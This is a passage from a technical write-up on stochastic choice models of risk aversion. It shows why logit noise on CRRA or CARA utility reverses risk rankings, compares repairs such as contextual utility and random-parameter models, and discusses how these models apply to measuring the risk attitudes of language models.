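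With more menus, we can therefore estimate r and s precisely for a single agent. But the model would not be monotone even if we knew both parameters exactly, because the reversal comes from the formula.

### The result for all ordered menus

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) proved in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2018, that the same thing happens under CRRA or CARA for every pair of lotteries that risk aversion can order. They call lottery X riskier than lottery Y if agents prefer X at low risk aversion and Y at high risk aversion, with only one switch between them. They exclude pairs in which one lottery dominates the other.

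In a Fechner model with the same noise for everyone, the probability of choosing the riskier lottery X rises with U(X) − U(Y). Monotonicity therefore requires this difference to keep falling as r rises. The difference must be negative for some value of r, because some agents prefer Y. But if all payoffs are at least 1, both expected utilities approach zero as r grows without limit, so the difference must eventually rise back toward zero. Where it rises, a more risk-averse agent is more likely to choose X. The same proof covers CARA utilities, which also approach zero, and it does not depend on the logistic curve.

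Apesteguia and Ballester also show that for each pair there is a critical value of r above which the probability of the riskier choice rises with r. This caps the estimates of r. Suppose a researcher fixes s at 1 and a language model takes the sure $8 in 70 calls out of 100. No value of r predicts a share above 51.1%, so maximum likelihood picks the r that predicts this maximum, about 1.49, just as it would if the model had taken the sure $8 in 99 calls.

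The critical value is often low. In one of their examples, the agent chooses between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $1 with 90% probability and $60 with 10%. Agents with r above 0.19 prefer the $5, and the reversal begins at r = 0.75. Larger payoffs worsen the problem by lowering the critical value towards the point of indifference. For the choice between a sure $8 and a gamble that pays $4 or $16, the critical value is 1.49. It falls to 1.15 if every payoff is a hundred times larger, and to 1.06 if every payoff is a million times larger, just above r = 1, where the agent is indifferent.

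To see whether this affects estimates, Apesteguia and Ballester reanalysed the choices of 253 people in a Danish experiment. They estimated r = 0.66 with noise on utility and 0.75 with a random-parameter model, which is always monotone for such pairs. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. They conclude that the usual model underestimates risk aversion, especially in cautious people. The ceiling would produce this pattern, but nobody knows the participants' true values, so the comparison can't show that 1.87 is right.

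Wilcox had found the problem earlier, in the narrower setting of three-outcome lotteries and logit noise. He proposed that one agent is "stochastically more risk averse" than another if it is more likely to pick the safer lottery in every pair with equal expected values. The standard theory of risk aversion doesn't guarantee this. It implies that if one agent is indifferent between a lottery and a safer one, a more risk-averse agent will not prefer the riskier one. It doesn't imply that the utility gap between the two lotteries keeps growing as risk aversion rises, and a Fechner model turns that gap into a choice probability. Blavatskyy (2011) similarly concluded in *Probabilistic risk aversion with an arbitrary outcome set* that comparisons of risk aversion are well defined in a trembling-hand model but not in a Fechner model.

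### When each agent has its own noise

Sung and Wincelberg show that estimating both r and the noise scale s for each agent isn't enough to solve this problem. Researchers often use this approach, which lets s shrink along with utilities as r grows.

In the paper's example, two people, Anne and Bob, choose between a sure amount and a 50-50 gamble with the same average payoff. Anne's coefficient of relative risk aversion, r, is 0.8, and Bob's is 0.3. Both make normally distributed errors, with a variance of 0.5 for Anne and 1 for Bob, so Anne is both more cautious and more precise. The table gives the predicted share of safe choices at the original payoffs and with every payoff tripled.

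| Menu | Anne | Bob | Anne, payoffs tripled | Bob, payoffs tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 or a gamble on $4 and $12 | 60% | 57% | 62% | 65% |
| $10 or a gamble on $4 and $16 | 65% | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| $14 or a gamble on $6 and $22 | 64% | 63% | 68% | 77% |

At the original payoffs, Anne chooses the safe option more often than Bob on all three menus. Tripling the payoffs reverses this, because it multiplies Anne's utility gap by about 1.25 and Bob's by about 2.16. On the first menu, Bob overtakes Anne once payoffs have roughly doubled.

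Suppose a researcher collects data only on the tripled menus. With enough choices, the fitted model will recover r = 0.8 for Anne and r = 0.3 for Bob, and so rank Anne as more risk-averse, even though Bob took the safe option more often on every menu. If Anne and Bob were two language models, ranking them by estimated r and ranking them by share of safe choices would give opposite orders.

Different parameters would change only the payoff size at which the reversal appears. For any two values of r, any two noise scales and any two lotteries with equal averages, one less spread out than the other, multiplying the payoffs by any large enough number makes the more risk-averse agent choose the safer lottery less often than the less risk-averse agent does. Under CARA, adding a large enough sum to every payoff has the same effect. Sung and Wincelberg also show that reversals still occur on some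 menus when the two agents have entirely different noise curves, subject only to mild smoothness conditions.

Their most general result also lets the noise vary from menu to menu, as it might if an agent paid more attention when more money was at stake. It turns on the second derivative of the utility function, u″(x), which measures how sharply utility bends at x. Adding a small fair risk with variance v to a sure amount x costs an agent about v·|u″(x)|/2 in utility. If A is the more risk-averse agent and B the other, the ratio

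u_B″(x)/u_A″(x)

measures how much more utility B loses than A when both face the same small risk. Sung and Wincelberg prove that reversals are unavoidable exactly when this ratio has no upper bound, provided that similar menus have similar noise.

For CRRA agents with parameters a > b, the ratio is (b/a)·x^(a−b), which grows without limit as x rises. For Anne and Bob it is 0.375·√x. Bob's errors have a standard deviation 1.41 times Anne's. On small risks, she therefore chooses the safe option more often than he does only while the ratio is below 1.41, which is when x is below about $14. Making Anne more precise raises this threshold, but no fixed level of precision removes it. Under CARA, the ratio grows exponentially with x.

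Even noise designed to cancel the effect of stakes doesn't restore monotonicity. Sung and Wincelberg construct an example in which each agent's noise falls as payoffs grow, at the rate that keeps its choice probabilities the same at every scale, but reversals remain on other menus.

The general theorem guarantees only that a reversal exists for some menu, and for a given pair of agents that menu could be one that no researcher would offer. The theorem also doesn't cover models in which choice probabilities jump at indifference. In the trembling-hand model, for example, the error rate stays constant right up to indifference, and there is no reversal as long as the more risk-averse agent doesn't tremble more. Sung and Wincelberg accept that a cautious but careless agent may sometimes choose the safe option less often than a bold and careful one. They object to utility functions that imply this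 for every pair of agents, and they suggest other functions that don't.

### What larger stakes do to the predictions

Multiplying all the payoffs in a menu by k turns each CRRA utility x^(1−r)/(1−r) into k^(1−r) times itself. The gap in expected utility grows or shrinks by the same factor:

U(kA) − U(kB) = k^(1−r)·(U(A) − U(B))

When r = 1, each utility rises by ln k and the gap stays the same. In *Risk Aversion and Stochastic Dominance*, Bruner (2007) derived the scaling factor and concluded that higher stakes should reduce errors in a Fechner model. That is correct for r below 1, the range of risk aversion in that paper, but when r is above 1, higher stakes should increase errors.

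In the next table, each agent initially makes its preferred choice 90% of the time in some menu with payoffs of around $10. We then multiply every payoff and keep each agent's noise scale fixed.

| r | Original payoffs | × 10 | × 1,000 | × 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1.1 | 90% | 85% | 75% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 90% | 67% | 52% | 50% |
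| 2 | 90% | 55% | 50% | 50% |

CRRA preferences don't depend on the scale of the payoffs, so each agent in the table prefers the same option in every column, and only the predicted noise changes. At r = 2, multiplying the payoffs by a thousand makes the predicted choice almost random, which is odd for a cautious agent when the stakes are high.

Because the prizes are usually imaginary, tests of language models can easily vary the stakes by a factor of a thousand, which experiments with human participants rarely do. Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles from $10 to $10 million, the same range as this table, and Claude Opus 5's choices at the top of that range implied an r slightly above 1. Even at r = 1.1, if an option is chosen 90% of the time at $10, a fit with a single noise scale would predict that the same option scaled up to $10 million is chosen only 63% of the time.

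In the thirty choices from the earlier example, an agent took a sure $6, $7 and $8 over the gamble 3, 7 and 9 times out of ten. Suppose the agent answers the same way when every payoff is a thousand times larger. CRRA with r ≈ 2 describes its preferences at both scales, but a logit with one value of s can fit only the first thirty choices well and gives both options nearly equal probability in the other thirty. With one s, the total log-likelihood is −36.3, compared with −31.0 if s can differ between the two scales, so the data are about 200 times less probable. The high-stakes choices add almost nothing to the estimate of r.

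CARA has the same problem when a fixed sum is added to every payoff. Adding x multiplies the utility gap between the options by e^(−αx). With α = 0.01, the value that Dhoot et al. and Zhang et al. used to score trained models, adding $500 to every payoff cuts the gap by a factor of about 150. An agent that chose an option 90% of the time would then choose it 50.4% of the time, even though a CARA agent's preferences don't depend on its existing wealth.

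### Is monotonicity too much to ask?

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, think the critics are right about the standard model but demand too much of models in general. They give the example of two lotteries, one that pays $4, $9 or $12 with equal probability and another that pays $4 with probability one third and $10 otherwise. A fairly risk-averse agent prefers the second, but an extremely risk-averse agent is nearly indifferent, because it cares about almost nothing except the worst outcome, which is $4 in both. Under CRRA, the preference for the second lottery is strongest at about r = 6 and weakens as r rises further. If the preference weakens, it's reasonable for the probability of choosing that lottery to fall too.

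They therefore propose a weaker requirement, based on how much money we would have to add to every payoff of the less attractive lottery to make the agent indifferent. This premium counts as negative while the agent still prefers the riskier lottery. The probability of the safer choice has to rise with r only in menus where the premium rises with r. I see no problem with the example of the shared worst outcome, but we still need to ask whether the weaker requirement allows the failures described above.

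Keffert and Schweizer prove that the premium always rises with risk aversion when one of the options is a sure payment. For the choice between a sure $8 and a gamble paying $4 or $16, the premium is $0.68 at r = 1.5, $1.21 at r = 2 and $1.96 at r = 3. But under the logit model with s = 0.0142, the share of safe choices falls from 95% to 65% over the same range. All three of Anne and Bob's menus include a sure payment, as do many of the menus that researchers offer to language models.

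Keffert and Schweizer share the worries about adding noise to expected utility, and their own estimates show how much a common noise scale can distort results. Using the same Danish data as Apesteguia and Ballester, they estimated r for each of the 253 participants. When everyone shared the same noise parameters, the estimates were compressed between −1 and 1. Giving each person their own parameters changed the estimate by more than 0.2 for 164 participants, and the new estimates mostly agreed with those from four other error models.

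Giving each language model its own noise scale helps the logit model estimate r, and if the menus have similar stakes, it may well do so about as well as its rivals. But individual noise scales don't fix the problem in Sung and Wincelberg's result, which arises when the same fitted model is used to predict how two agents will compare on menus outside the range the study covered.

### Do more risk-averse people choose safely more often?

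This would matter less if very risk-averse people really did choose more erratically, as the logit model predicts. Bruner tested this prediction in an experiment published in 2017. Participants made three sets of ten choices, in an order randomized for each person. Two sets measured risk aversion by offering a choice between a sure $5 and various lotteries. The other set offered pairs of lotteries with equal average payoffs, such as a 50% chance of $2 and a 10% chance of $10. Every risk-averse person should prefer the less spread-out lottery in such a pair, so choosing the other one counts as an error.

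In the 2007 version, 76% of risk-averse participants and 96% of very risk-averse participants chose the safer lottery at least seven times out of ten. In the final version, which covered 106 people, the more risk-averse group made fewer errors on every decision. About a third of participants had an estimated r in the range where the CRRA utility gap shrinks as r rises, so a Fechner model with common noise would have predicted more errors from the most cautious of them. Sung and Wincelberg cite the result as evidence against the reversals.

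The evidence is weaker than it looks because noise affects both measurements. Someone who answers at random takes the safe $5 about five times out of ten. In the final version, that was just enough to count as risk-averse, but well short of the more than seven needed for the highly risk-averse group. The same person also makes many errors when choosing between two lotteries. Careless participants would therefore mostly end up in the less risk-averse group and raise its error rate, even if caution and precision were unrelated. The experiment also used payoffs of $20 or less, so we can't infer from it whether cautious people become erratic when the stakes are a thousand times higher.

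A researcher could test this more cleanly with language models. They could rank the models by certainty equivalent, which symmetric noise doesn't affect. Then, in separate calls, they could offer each model pairs of lotteries with equal average payoffs, at several scales, and measure how often it picks the riskier one.

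## Can the ordering be repaired while noise stays on utility?

The reversals arise because the size of a utility gap depends on both r and how much better one option is. Economists have tried to remove the reversals by rescaling the gap, converting it into dollars, or replacing CRRA and CARA with other utility functions. These repairs keep the idea that errors are most common when the options are close in value. Each works on some menus and adds an assumption. Most of the examples below give all agents the same noise scale, so that differences in carelessness don't affect the order.

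### Dividing by the range of utilities in the menu

The simplest repair is to multiply each agent's utility by a number that makes different agents comparable. The most promising of the versions Wilcox considered gives every agent's utility function the same slope at one payoff, z. He checked it against an experiment in which 53 people each made 500 choices involving payoffs of £0, £50, £100 and £150. When he fitted each person's choices separately, the more risk-averse people had smaller noise scales, in roughly the pattern that equal slopes at £69 would produce. On that experiment's equal-average menus, any z above about £60 prevents reversals. But £69 would not prevent them if the same people chose among payoffs of £100, £150 and £200, and any fixed z fails once the payoffs are large enough.

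Wilcox therefore let the rescaling change with the menu. His contextual utility model divides the utility gap by the range of utilities in the menu:

P(A) = F((U(A) − U(B)) / (s·(u(z_max) − u(z_min))))

Here z_max and z_min are the largest and smallest payoffs in either option. For a sure $8 against a 50-50 chance of $4 or $16, a logistic curve with s = 0.1 gives these predictions:

| r | Utility advantage of the sure $8 | Utility range of the menu | Advantage divided by range | Sure $8 chosen |
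|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12 | −0.167 | 16% |
| 1 | 0 | 1.386 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.0313 | 0.1875 | 0.167 | 84% |
| 3 | 0.0088 | 0.0293 | 0.300 | 95% |

The utility gap still shrinks between r = 2 and r = 3, but the range shrinks faster.

Dividing by the utility range always repairs the ordering when there are three payoffs. It amounts to giving the worst payoff a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, so agents can differ only in v, the utility of the middle payoff. A 1964 theorem by the economist John Pratt implies that v is higher for a more risk-averse agent. Suppose the safer option has p more probability on the middle payoff than the riskier one, and q less on the best payoff. The rescaled gap is then p·v − q, which rises with v. In the example, p = 1 and q = ½, and v rises from 0.33 at r = 0 to 0.80 at r = 3.

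The argument extends to any menu in which the riskier option pays only the best or the worst amount. The riskier option's rescaled utility is then the same for every agent, while the safer option's rises with r. Such menus include the choice between a sure payment and a two-payoff gamble that many studies offer language models.

Contextual utility also deals with the problem of stakes. Under CRRA, multiplying every payoff by 1,000 changes the gap and the range by the same factor, so the choice probabilities stay the same. Tripling the payoffs therefore no longer puts Bob ahead of Anne, and an agent with r = 2 no longer chooses at random when the stakes are high. Under CARA, adding the same sum to every payoff has no effect either. But the model can't describe an agent that takes more care when more money is at stake, unless s also changes with the stakes.

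Apesteguia and Ballester show that the repair can fail when the riskier option has middle payoffs of its own. Both lotteries in their example pay $50 on average:

| Lottery | $0 | $10 | $50 | $90 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 5% | – | 90% | – | 5% |
| Riskier | 10% | 40% | – | 40% | 10% |

With s = 0.1, an agent with r = 0.7 chooses the safer lottery 72% of the time, and an agent with r = 0.9 chooses it 68% of the time. The rescaled utility of $10 is 0.50 for the first agent and 0.79 for the second, while that of $50 rises only from 0.81 to 0.93. The riskier lottery has a 40% chance of paying $10, so its expected utility rises more than the safer lottery's.

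Both lotteries have the same worst payoff, so this example may not count against the model under Keffert and Schweizer's weaker requirement. They found another example that does, in which one lottery pays $2, $3, $8 or $10 with equal probability and the other pays $4 or $7. The premium for the safer lottery rises with r throughout, but the predicted share of safe choices eventually falls. With s = 0.1, the share peaks at 93.5% near r = 5.5 and then declines towards 92.4%, a drop small enough that a researcher could reasonably ignore it.

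I think the assumption about noise is a bigger concern. An extreme payoff widens the range by the same amount however unlikely it is. A risk-neutral agent with s = 0.1 mistakenly takes the sure $8 in 16% of calls. Now suppose each option has a 1-in-1,000 chance of paying $1,000 instead. The difference in expected value barely changes, but the range grows from $12 to $996 and the predicted error rate rises to 49.5%. Wilcox motivates the assumption with experiments from the 1950s, in which people confused particular tones more often when the experiment used a wider range of tones. Even if people judge lotteries in a similar way, a language model that calculates expected values may not.

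### Measuring the gap in dollars

Another repair replaces utilities with certainty equivalents (CE):

P(A) = F((CE(A) − CE(B))/s)

The noise scale is now in dollars, so it means the same thing for every agent. If one option is a sure payment, only the gamble's certainty equivalent changes with r. It falls as r rises, so agents with higher r are more likely to choose the sure payment. With s = $1, agents with r = 0, 1, 2 and 3 choose the sure $8 in 12%, 50%, 83% and 92% of calls, respectively.

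Under CRRA, multiplying the payoffs by 1,000 also multiplies the gap in certainty equivalents by 1,000. With a fixed s, the model then predicts almost no errors at high stakes. If that prediction is wrong, the researcher can measure s as a percentage of the menu's average payoff, which doesn't affect the ordering.

When both options are risky, the ordering can fail badly. Suppose both pay $4 with 90% probability. The rest of the time, the safer option pays $100 and the riskier one pays $50 or $150 with equal probability. With a noise scale of 10 cents, the predictions are:

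| r | Gap in certainty equivalents | Safer option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 cents | 87% |
| 1 | 7.9 cents | 69% |
| 2 | 0.65 cents | 52% |

The agent with r = 2 values both options at about $4.42. The utility gap between them comes from the large payoffs, but it is converted into dollars at the marginal utility near $4.42, where an extra dollar adds about 500 times as much utility as it does at $100. For the agent with r = 0.5, which values the options at nearly $8, that ratio is less than four. Giving the cautious agent a smaller noise scale can restore the order on this menu, but raising the three large payoffs far enough reverses it again.

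Sung and Wincelberg prove that this happens for any two CRRA agents, or any two CARA agents, even when each has its own noise. Dividing the gap in certainty equivalents by s gives the same number as dividing the utility gap by

s′ = s·(U(A) − U(B))/(CE(A) − CE(B)).

So noise on certainty equivalents is noise on utility whose scale changes smoothly from menu to menu. Their reversal theorem already covers every such scale.

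Keffert and Schweizer would not object to the example with the $4 payoff, because the premium for the safer option also falls, from about 15 cents at r = 0.5 to less than 1 cent at r = 2. Under CARA, they can defend the whole model this way. Adding a sum to every payoff of a lottery raises a CARA agent's certainty equivalent by that sum, so the premium equals the gap between the two options' certainty equivalents. With a shared noise scale, the probability of the safer choice can therefore fall only where the premium falls.

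They also prove that this defence works only for CARA. Under CRRA, certainty-equivalent noise gives the wrong ordering on 36 of the 40 menus in the Danish experiment, and the other four are choices between two sure amounts. One of the 36 is a choice between equal chances of 4,500 or 50 kroner and equal chances of 2,500 or 1,000. The gap in certainty equivalents is 1,107 kroner at r = 1, peaks at about 1,344 near r = 1.67 and drops to 1,242 at r = 3. Keffert and Schweizer call such violations fairly drastic, but with a noise scale of 500 kroner, the share of safe choices on this menu falls only from 94% to 92% between r = 1.67 and r = 3. They find that individual estimates from this model barely depend on whether people share a noise scale, because the gaps stay similar in size as r changes.

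Their own solution puts the noise on the premium. On the same menu, the premium is 455 kroner at r = 1, 776 at r = 2 and 893 at r = 3, so the probability of the safer choice keeps rising. By construction, this model satisfies their weaker requirement on every two-option menu. With three options, it can give a higher probability to a gamble the agent likes less. An agent with r = 2 prefers a 50-50 chance of $2 or $3 to a 50-50 chance of $1 or $10. But the second gamble needs a smaller premium to match a sure $4, so when all three are on the menu, the model predicts that the agent will pick the second gamble more often than the first.

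### Choosing a different utility function

Sung and Wincelberg keep ordinary Fechner noise and give up CRRA and CARA instead. To escape their own theorem, they look for utility functions whose curvature ratio, u_B″(x)/u_A″(x) with A as the more risk-averse agent, never exceeds some number k. The function k·u_A − u_B is then concave, meaning that it never bends upwards. The average of a concave function is at least as high for a lottery S as for a more spread-out lottery R with the same average payoff. Therefore

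k·(U_A(S) − U_A(R)) ≥ U_B(S) − U_B(R).

If A's noise scale is no more than 1/k times B's, A chooses S at least as often as B on every such menu. A bounded ratio therefore makes the right order possible but doesn't guarantee it, since A's noise scale may exceed that limit.

One family that meets the condition comes from hyperbolic absolute risk aversion, or HARA. We can write it as CRRA with a constant w added to every payoff:

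u(x) = (x + w)^(1−r)/(1−r), or ln(x + w) when r = 1.

In the equicautious version, all agents have the same r and differ only in w, which acts like existing wealth, so a smaller w means more risk aversion. With r = 2, an agent with w = 0 values a 50/50 gamble between $4 and $16 at $6.40, one with w = 8 values it at $8, and one with w = 20 values it at $8.80. The curvature ratio, ((x + w_A)/(x + w_B))^(r+1), is below 1 at every x when w_A < w_B, so a shared noise scale is enough to repair the ordering. If that scale is s = 0.0142 and the alternative is a sure $10, the gamble's average, the three agents choose the sure payment in 98%, 62% and 52% of calls.

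That guarantee covers only options with equal averages. If the sure payment is $8, the agent with w = 20 takes it in 48.3% of calls. An agent with w = 100 takes it in 49.8%, even though it values the gamble at $9.67 and so has more reason than the first agent to refuse the $8. Lowering the first agent's noise widens the gap. Raising its noise can correct the ordering on this menu, but then reverses it on equal-average menus with large payoffs.

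HARA also predicts that relative risk aversion, r·x/(x + w), rises towards r as payoffs grow. Mikaelson and colleagues found a rise in two of their language models, so the direction may be right. But at very large stakes every agent in the family has nearly the same risk attitude, and if r is above 1 and s is fixed, their choices all approach 50/50. If agents have different values of r, reversals become unavoidable again. The same is true of expo-power utility, a popular generalisation of CARA.

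The other families mix two utility functions. Sum-power utility combines two CRRA functions, and sum-ex combines two CARA functions. Sung and Wincelberg put a weight a on the more risk-averse function f and 1 − a on the less risk-averse function g. Dividing by 1 − a leaves preferences unchanged and gives

u(x) = g(x) + θ·f(x), where θ = a/(1 − a).

The researcher chooses f and g, which set the upper and lower limits of risk aversion, and estimates θ. Suppose g(x) = x, which is risk-neutral, and f(x) = −1/x, which is CRRA with r = 2. The utility advantage of the sure $8 is −2 + 0.03125θ. With s = 1, agents with θ = 0, 64 and 128 choose the $8 in 12%, 50% and 88% of calls. If the researcher does not divide by 1 − a, a shared noise scale can still produce reversals.

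These mixtures also work for options with different averages, as long as rising risk aversion can only move agents from the riskier option to the safer one. The decision theorist David Bell pointed out another advantage, that an agent with sum-ex utility switches between two gambles at most once as its wealth grows.

However, sum-power utility makes agents less risk-averse as payoffs grow, the opposite of what Mikaelson and colleagues found in those two language models. In the example, the agent with θ = 64 values the gamble on $4 or $16 at $8, which is 20% below the gamble's average payoff. If every payoff is ten times larger, the agent values the gamble at $99.64, less than half a percent below the average. Raising the lower limit, for example to r = 0.5, would make this change smaller but not reverse it.

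### Utilities that are linear in the risk parameter

The mixtures work because θ enters the utility function linearly. For any menu, the utility gap between the safer and the riskier option is therefore a straight line in θ. If agents switch from the riskier option to the safer one as θ rises, that line slopes upwards, so the gap keeps rising with θ and never turns back towards zero as the CRRA gap does.

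Apesteguia and Ballester prove the same for mean-variance utility, which is the average payoff minus ω times the variance. The gamble on $4 or $16 has a variance of 36, so the sure $8 has an advantage over the gamble of −2 + 36ω, which rises steadily with ω and equals zero at ω = 1/18.

An agent with mean-variance utility can, however, prefer less money to more. With ω = 0.1, it values a free ticket with a 10% chance of $20 at 2 − 0.1 × 36 = −1.6. It would therefore choose nothing over the ticket, even though the ticket can't lose money.

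Quadratic utility, which one study of language models uses, subtracts a multiple of the average squared payoff instead:

u(x) = x − b·x²

This is a form of expected utility, and the advantage of the sure $8 is −2 + 72b, again a straight line in b. But u reaches a maximum at x = 1/(2b) and then falls. An agent with b = 0.04 prefers $12.50 to any larger amount and values $16 the same as $9. To avoid this, the researcher has to keep b low enough that u doesn't peak below the largest payoff. With a top payoff of $16, b can't exceed 1/32, and the most cautious agent allowed values the gamble at $7.51. That corresponds to r of about 1.26 under CRRA, so the model can't represent an agent as cautious as r = 2.

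Quadratic utility also makes agents more cautious as they get richer, whereas people usually become more willing to take a given risk. An agent with b = 0.02 prefers the gamble to the sure $8. If we add $8 to every payoff, it prefers the sure payment, now $16, to a gamble on $12 or $24. Quadratic utility may still be a good approximation when payoffs cover a narrow range well below the maximum, but extrapolating from it to larger stakes is unreliable.

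### How the repairs compare

The second column lists menus on which agents with the same noise scale keep the right order.

| Repair | Menus covered | Remaining failure | Extra assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual utility | Three payoffs in total, or a riskier option that pays only the best or worst amount | Some menus where the riskier option has middle payoffs | Noise grows with the menu's utility range |
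| Certainty-equivalent noise | One sure option; under CARA, also any menu where the premium rises with risk aversion | Many choices between two gambles under CRRA | Agents make errors in dollars |
| Noise on the premium | Any two-option menu where the premium rises with risk aversion | Menus where the premium falls | Agents compare options by the sum needed to equalise them |
| Equicautious HARA | Options with equal averages | Some menus with unequal averages | Agents share r and differ only in w |
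| Sum-ex and sum-power, using θ | All menus that risk aversion can order | Implausible changes in risk aversion at other stakes | The researcher knows the limits of risk aversion |
| Mean-variance and quadratic utility | All menus that risk aversion can order | Agents may prefer less money | Two summary numbers describe each lottery |

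## What changes when the randomness is in the risk parameter?

Every repair so far gives the agent one fixed risk attitude and puts the errors in its comparison of the options. In the random-parameter model, the agent compares the options without error, but its risk attitude changes from one choice to the next. Each time it faces a menu, it draws a new value of r from a distribution and takes the option with the higher expected utility at that value.

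The idea is about as old as the logit. Becker and DeGroot (1974), in *Stochastic Models of Choice Behavior*, reprinted their 1963 work with the economist Jacob Marschak on choice with randomly varying utility. Loomes and Sugden (1995), in *Incorporating a stochastic element into decision theories*, developed it as a third approach, alongside the constant error rate of Camerer and Harless and the error on utilities of Orme and Hey. Economists also call it the random preference model. Some call it a random utility model, but that is the usual name for a Fechner model with a shock on each option, so only the equation shows which model a paper uses.

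### Choice shares as shares of draws

Take the choice between a sure $8 and a 50-50 chance of $4 or $16. The agent prefers the $8 whenever it draws an r above 1, the menu's indifference point, so the probability of the safe choice is the share of draws above 1. Suppose r follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly fat tails, with mean μ and scale τ. If r* is the indifference point, then

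P(safe) = 1/(1 + exp(−(μ − r*)/τ)).

The curve is the same as in the logit model, but its input is the difference between two risk parameters instead of two utilities. The next table uses τ = 0.25, which puts about 90% of draws within 0.74 of the mean. The last column repeats the logit predictions for an agent whose r is fixed at the value on the left.

| Mean of r | Sure $8 chosen, r drawn afresh | Sure $8 chosen, logit with s = 0.0142 |
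|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 88% | 95% |
| 2 | 98% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.97% | 65% |

The share of safe choices never falls as μ rises. Raising μ by 0.1 adds 0.1 to every draw, so draws already above the indifference point stay above it, and a few that were below may cross it. Apesteguia and Ballester use this argument to prove that the model is monotone for every pair of options that risk aversion can order, whatever the shape of the distribution.

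The proof assumes that the agents' draws have the same spread. When the spreads differ, an agent that is more cautious on average can still choose the safe option less often if its draws vary more. For example, an agent with μ = 2 and τ = 1 takes the sure $8 in 73% of calls, while one with μ = 1.5 and τ = 0.25 takes it in 88%. For these two agents, the reversal occurs on every menu whose indifference point is below 1.33. Unlike the reversal between Anne and Bob, it doesn't depend on the size of the payoffs, because scaling them doesn't change a CRRA agent's indifference point or choice shares.

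That makes a difference when stakes vary. The agent in the earlier example took a sure $6, $7 and $8 over the gamble 3, 7 and 9 times out of ten. The random-parameter model fits those thirty choices with μ = 1.97 and τ = 0.45, and its log-likelihood of −15.47 is almost equal to the logit's −15.49. The logit estimate of r was 1.95, so the choice of model hardly matters on this data. If the agent also answers the same way with payoffs a thousand times larger, the random-parameter model fits all sixty choices with the same μ and τ. Its log-likelihood is then −30.9, compared with −36.3 for a logit with one noise scale, which makes the data about 200 times as probable under the random-parameter model. Like contextual utility, though, the random-parameter model can't describe an agent that takes more care at higher stakes unless its noise parameter changes with the stakes.

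### The Danish choices, estimated both ways

Apesteguia and Ballester's estimates for the 253 Danish participants, 0.66 with noise on utility and 0.75 with a random parameter, come from lists of choices between two gambles. In one list, the riskier gamble paid 3,850 kroner or 100, and the safer one paid 2,000 or 1,600. Both gambles had the same chance of the higher payoff, which rose from 10% at the top of the list to 100% at the bottom. Apesteguia and Ballester pooled all 7,928 choices as though a single agent had made them, and added a tremble to both models. They then repeated the estimation for the participants who had chosen the safer gamble most often. The last column converts each pair of estimates into values for the gamble on $4 or $16.

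| Participants | r with noise on utility | r with a random parameter | Value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.66 | 0.75 | $8.67 or $8.49 |
| More risk-averse half | 1.03 | 1.23 | $7.94 or $7.57 |
| Most risk-averse fifth | 1.46 | 1.87 | $7.17 or $6.57 |

The gap for the whole sample is statistically significant (95% interval 0.07 to 0.13) but worth only 18 cents on this gamble. It is worth 60 cents for the most cautious fifth of the sample.

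The spread of r stayed between 0.35 and 0.40 in every group. The noise scale on utility was about 470 times smaller for the most cautious fifth than for the full sample, because CRRA utilities shrink as r rises. When Apesteguia and Ballester held each model's noise at its full-sample value, the logit estimate of r for the most cautious fifth was 0.71, barely above the full-sample estimate, while the random-parameter estimate was 1.92. A study that gives several language models the same noise scale on utility could therefore report that a very cautious one is nearly average.

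Choices about time provide something like a placebo test. The same participants chose between smaller sums sooner and larger sums later, and Apesteguia and Ballester estimated their yearly discount rate under both models. For time preferences, the reversal in these menus begins only at implausibly high discount rates of 425% a year or more, so the two models should agree, and their estimates were 27% and 26%. This supports the explanation that the shape of CRRA utility causes the gap in r, since moving the noise made no such difference here.

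### Answers that no draw can produce

In the last row of each Danish list, both options were certain amounts, such as 3,850 and 2,000 kroner. No value of r makes an agent prefer the smaller amount, so the random-parameter model gives that choice a probability of exactly zero. If even one person chooses it by mistake, the joint likelihood of all 7,928 choices is zero whatever the mean and spread of r, so maximum likelihood cannot estimate them.

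People occasionally tick the wrong box. Loomes and Sugden saw a few choices of dominated options in their 1998 experiment, and a random parameter can't account for them. The standard remedy is to add a tremble, a small probability that the agent picks at random. *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice* (Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden, 2002) compared random-parameter, Fechner and trembling-hand models, and combinations of them, on the choices of two groups of 46 people. With a tremble rate of 2%, the dominated option in a pair is chosen 1% of the time, which is enough to keep one slip from badly distorting the estimate. If agents share a tremble rate, the model also stays monotone.

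When the randomness is in the risk parameter, the tremble has to account for more of the bad choices than in a logit, where noise on utility can explain some of them. In the Danish data, Apesteguia and Ballester estimated tremble rates of about 10% with the random parameter and 7% with the logit.

Sung and Wincelberg leave models with a random risk parameter out of their study of reversals because of a related objection. Every risk-averse agent prefers a sure $10 to the gamble on $4 or $16, which also pays $10 on average. If every draw of r implies risk aversion, the model predicts that the agent will take the $10 every time, so it can't describe agents that differ in how reliably they pick the safer of two such options.

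The objection is correct if draws are always above zero, but a logistic distribution has no lower limit. With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.25, 12% of draws are below zero, so the agent takes the gamble in 12% of calls. With μ = 2 and the same τ, it takes the gamble in about 1 in 3,000 calls. The prediction for equal-average menus therefore depends on the lower tail of the distribution, which researchers tend to choose for convenience. If they choose a lognormal distribution to keep r positive, the likelihood becomes zero the first time the agent takes the gamble on such a menu.

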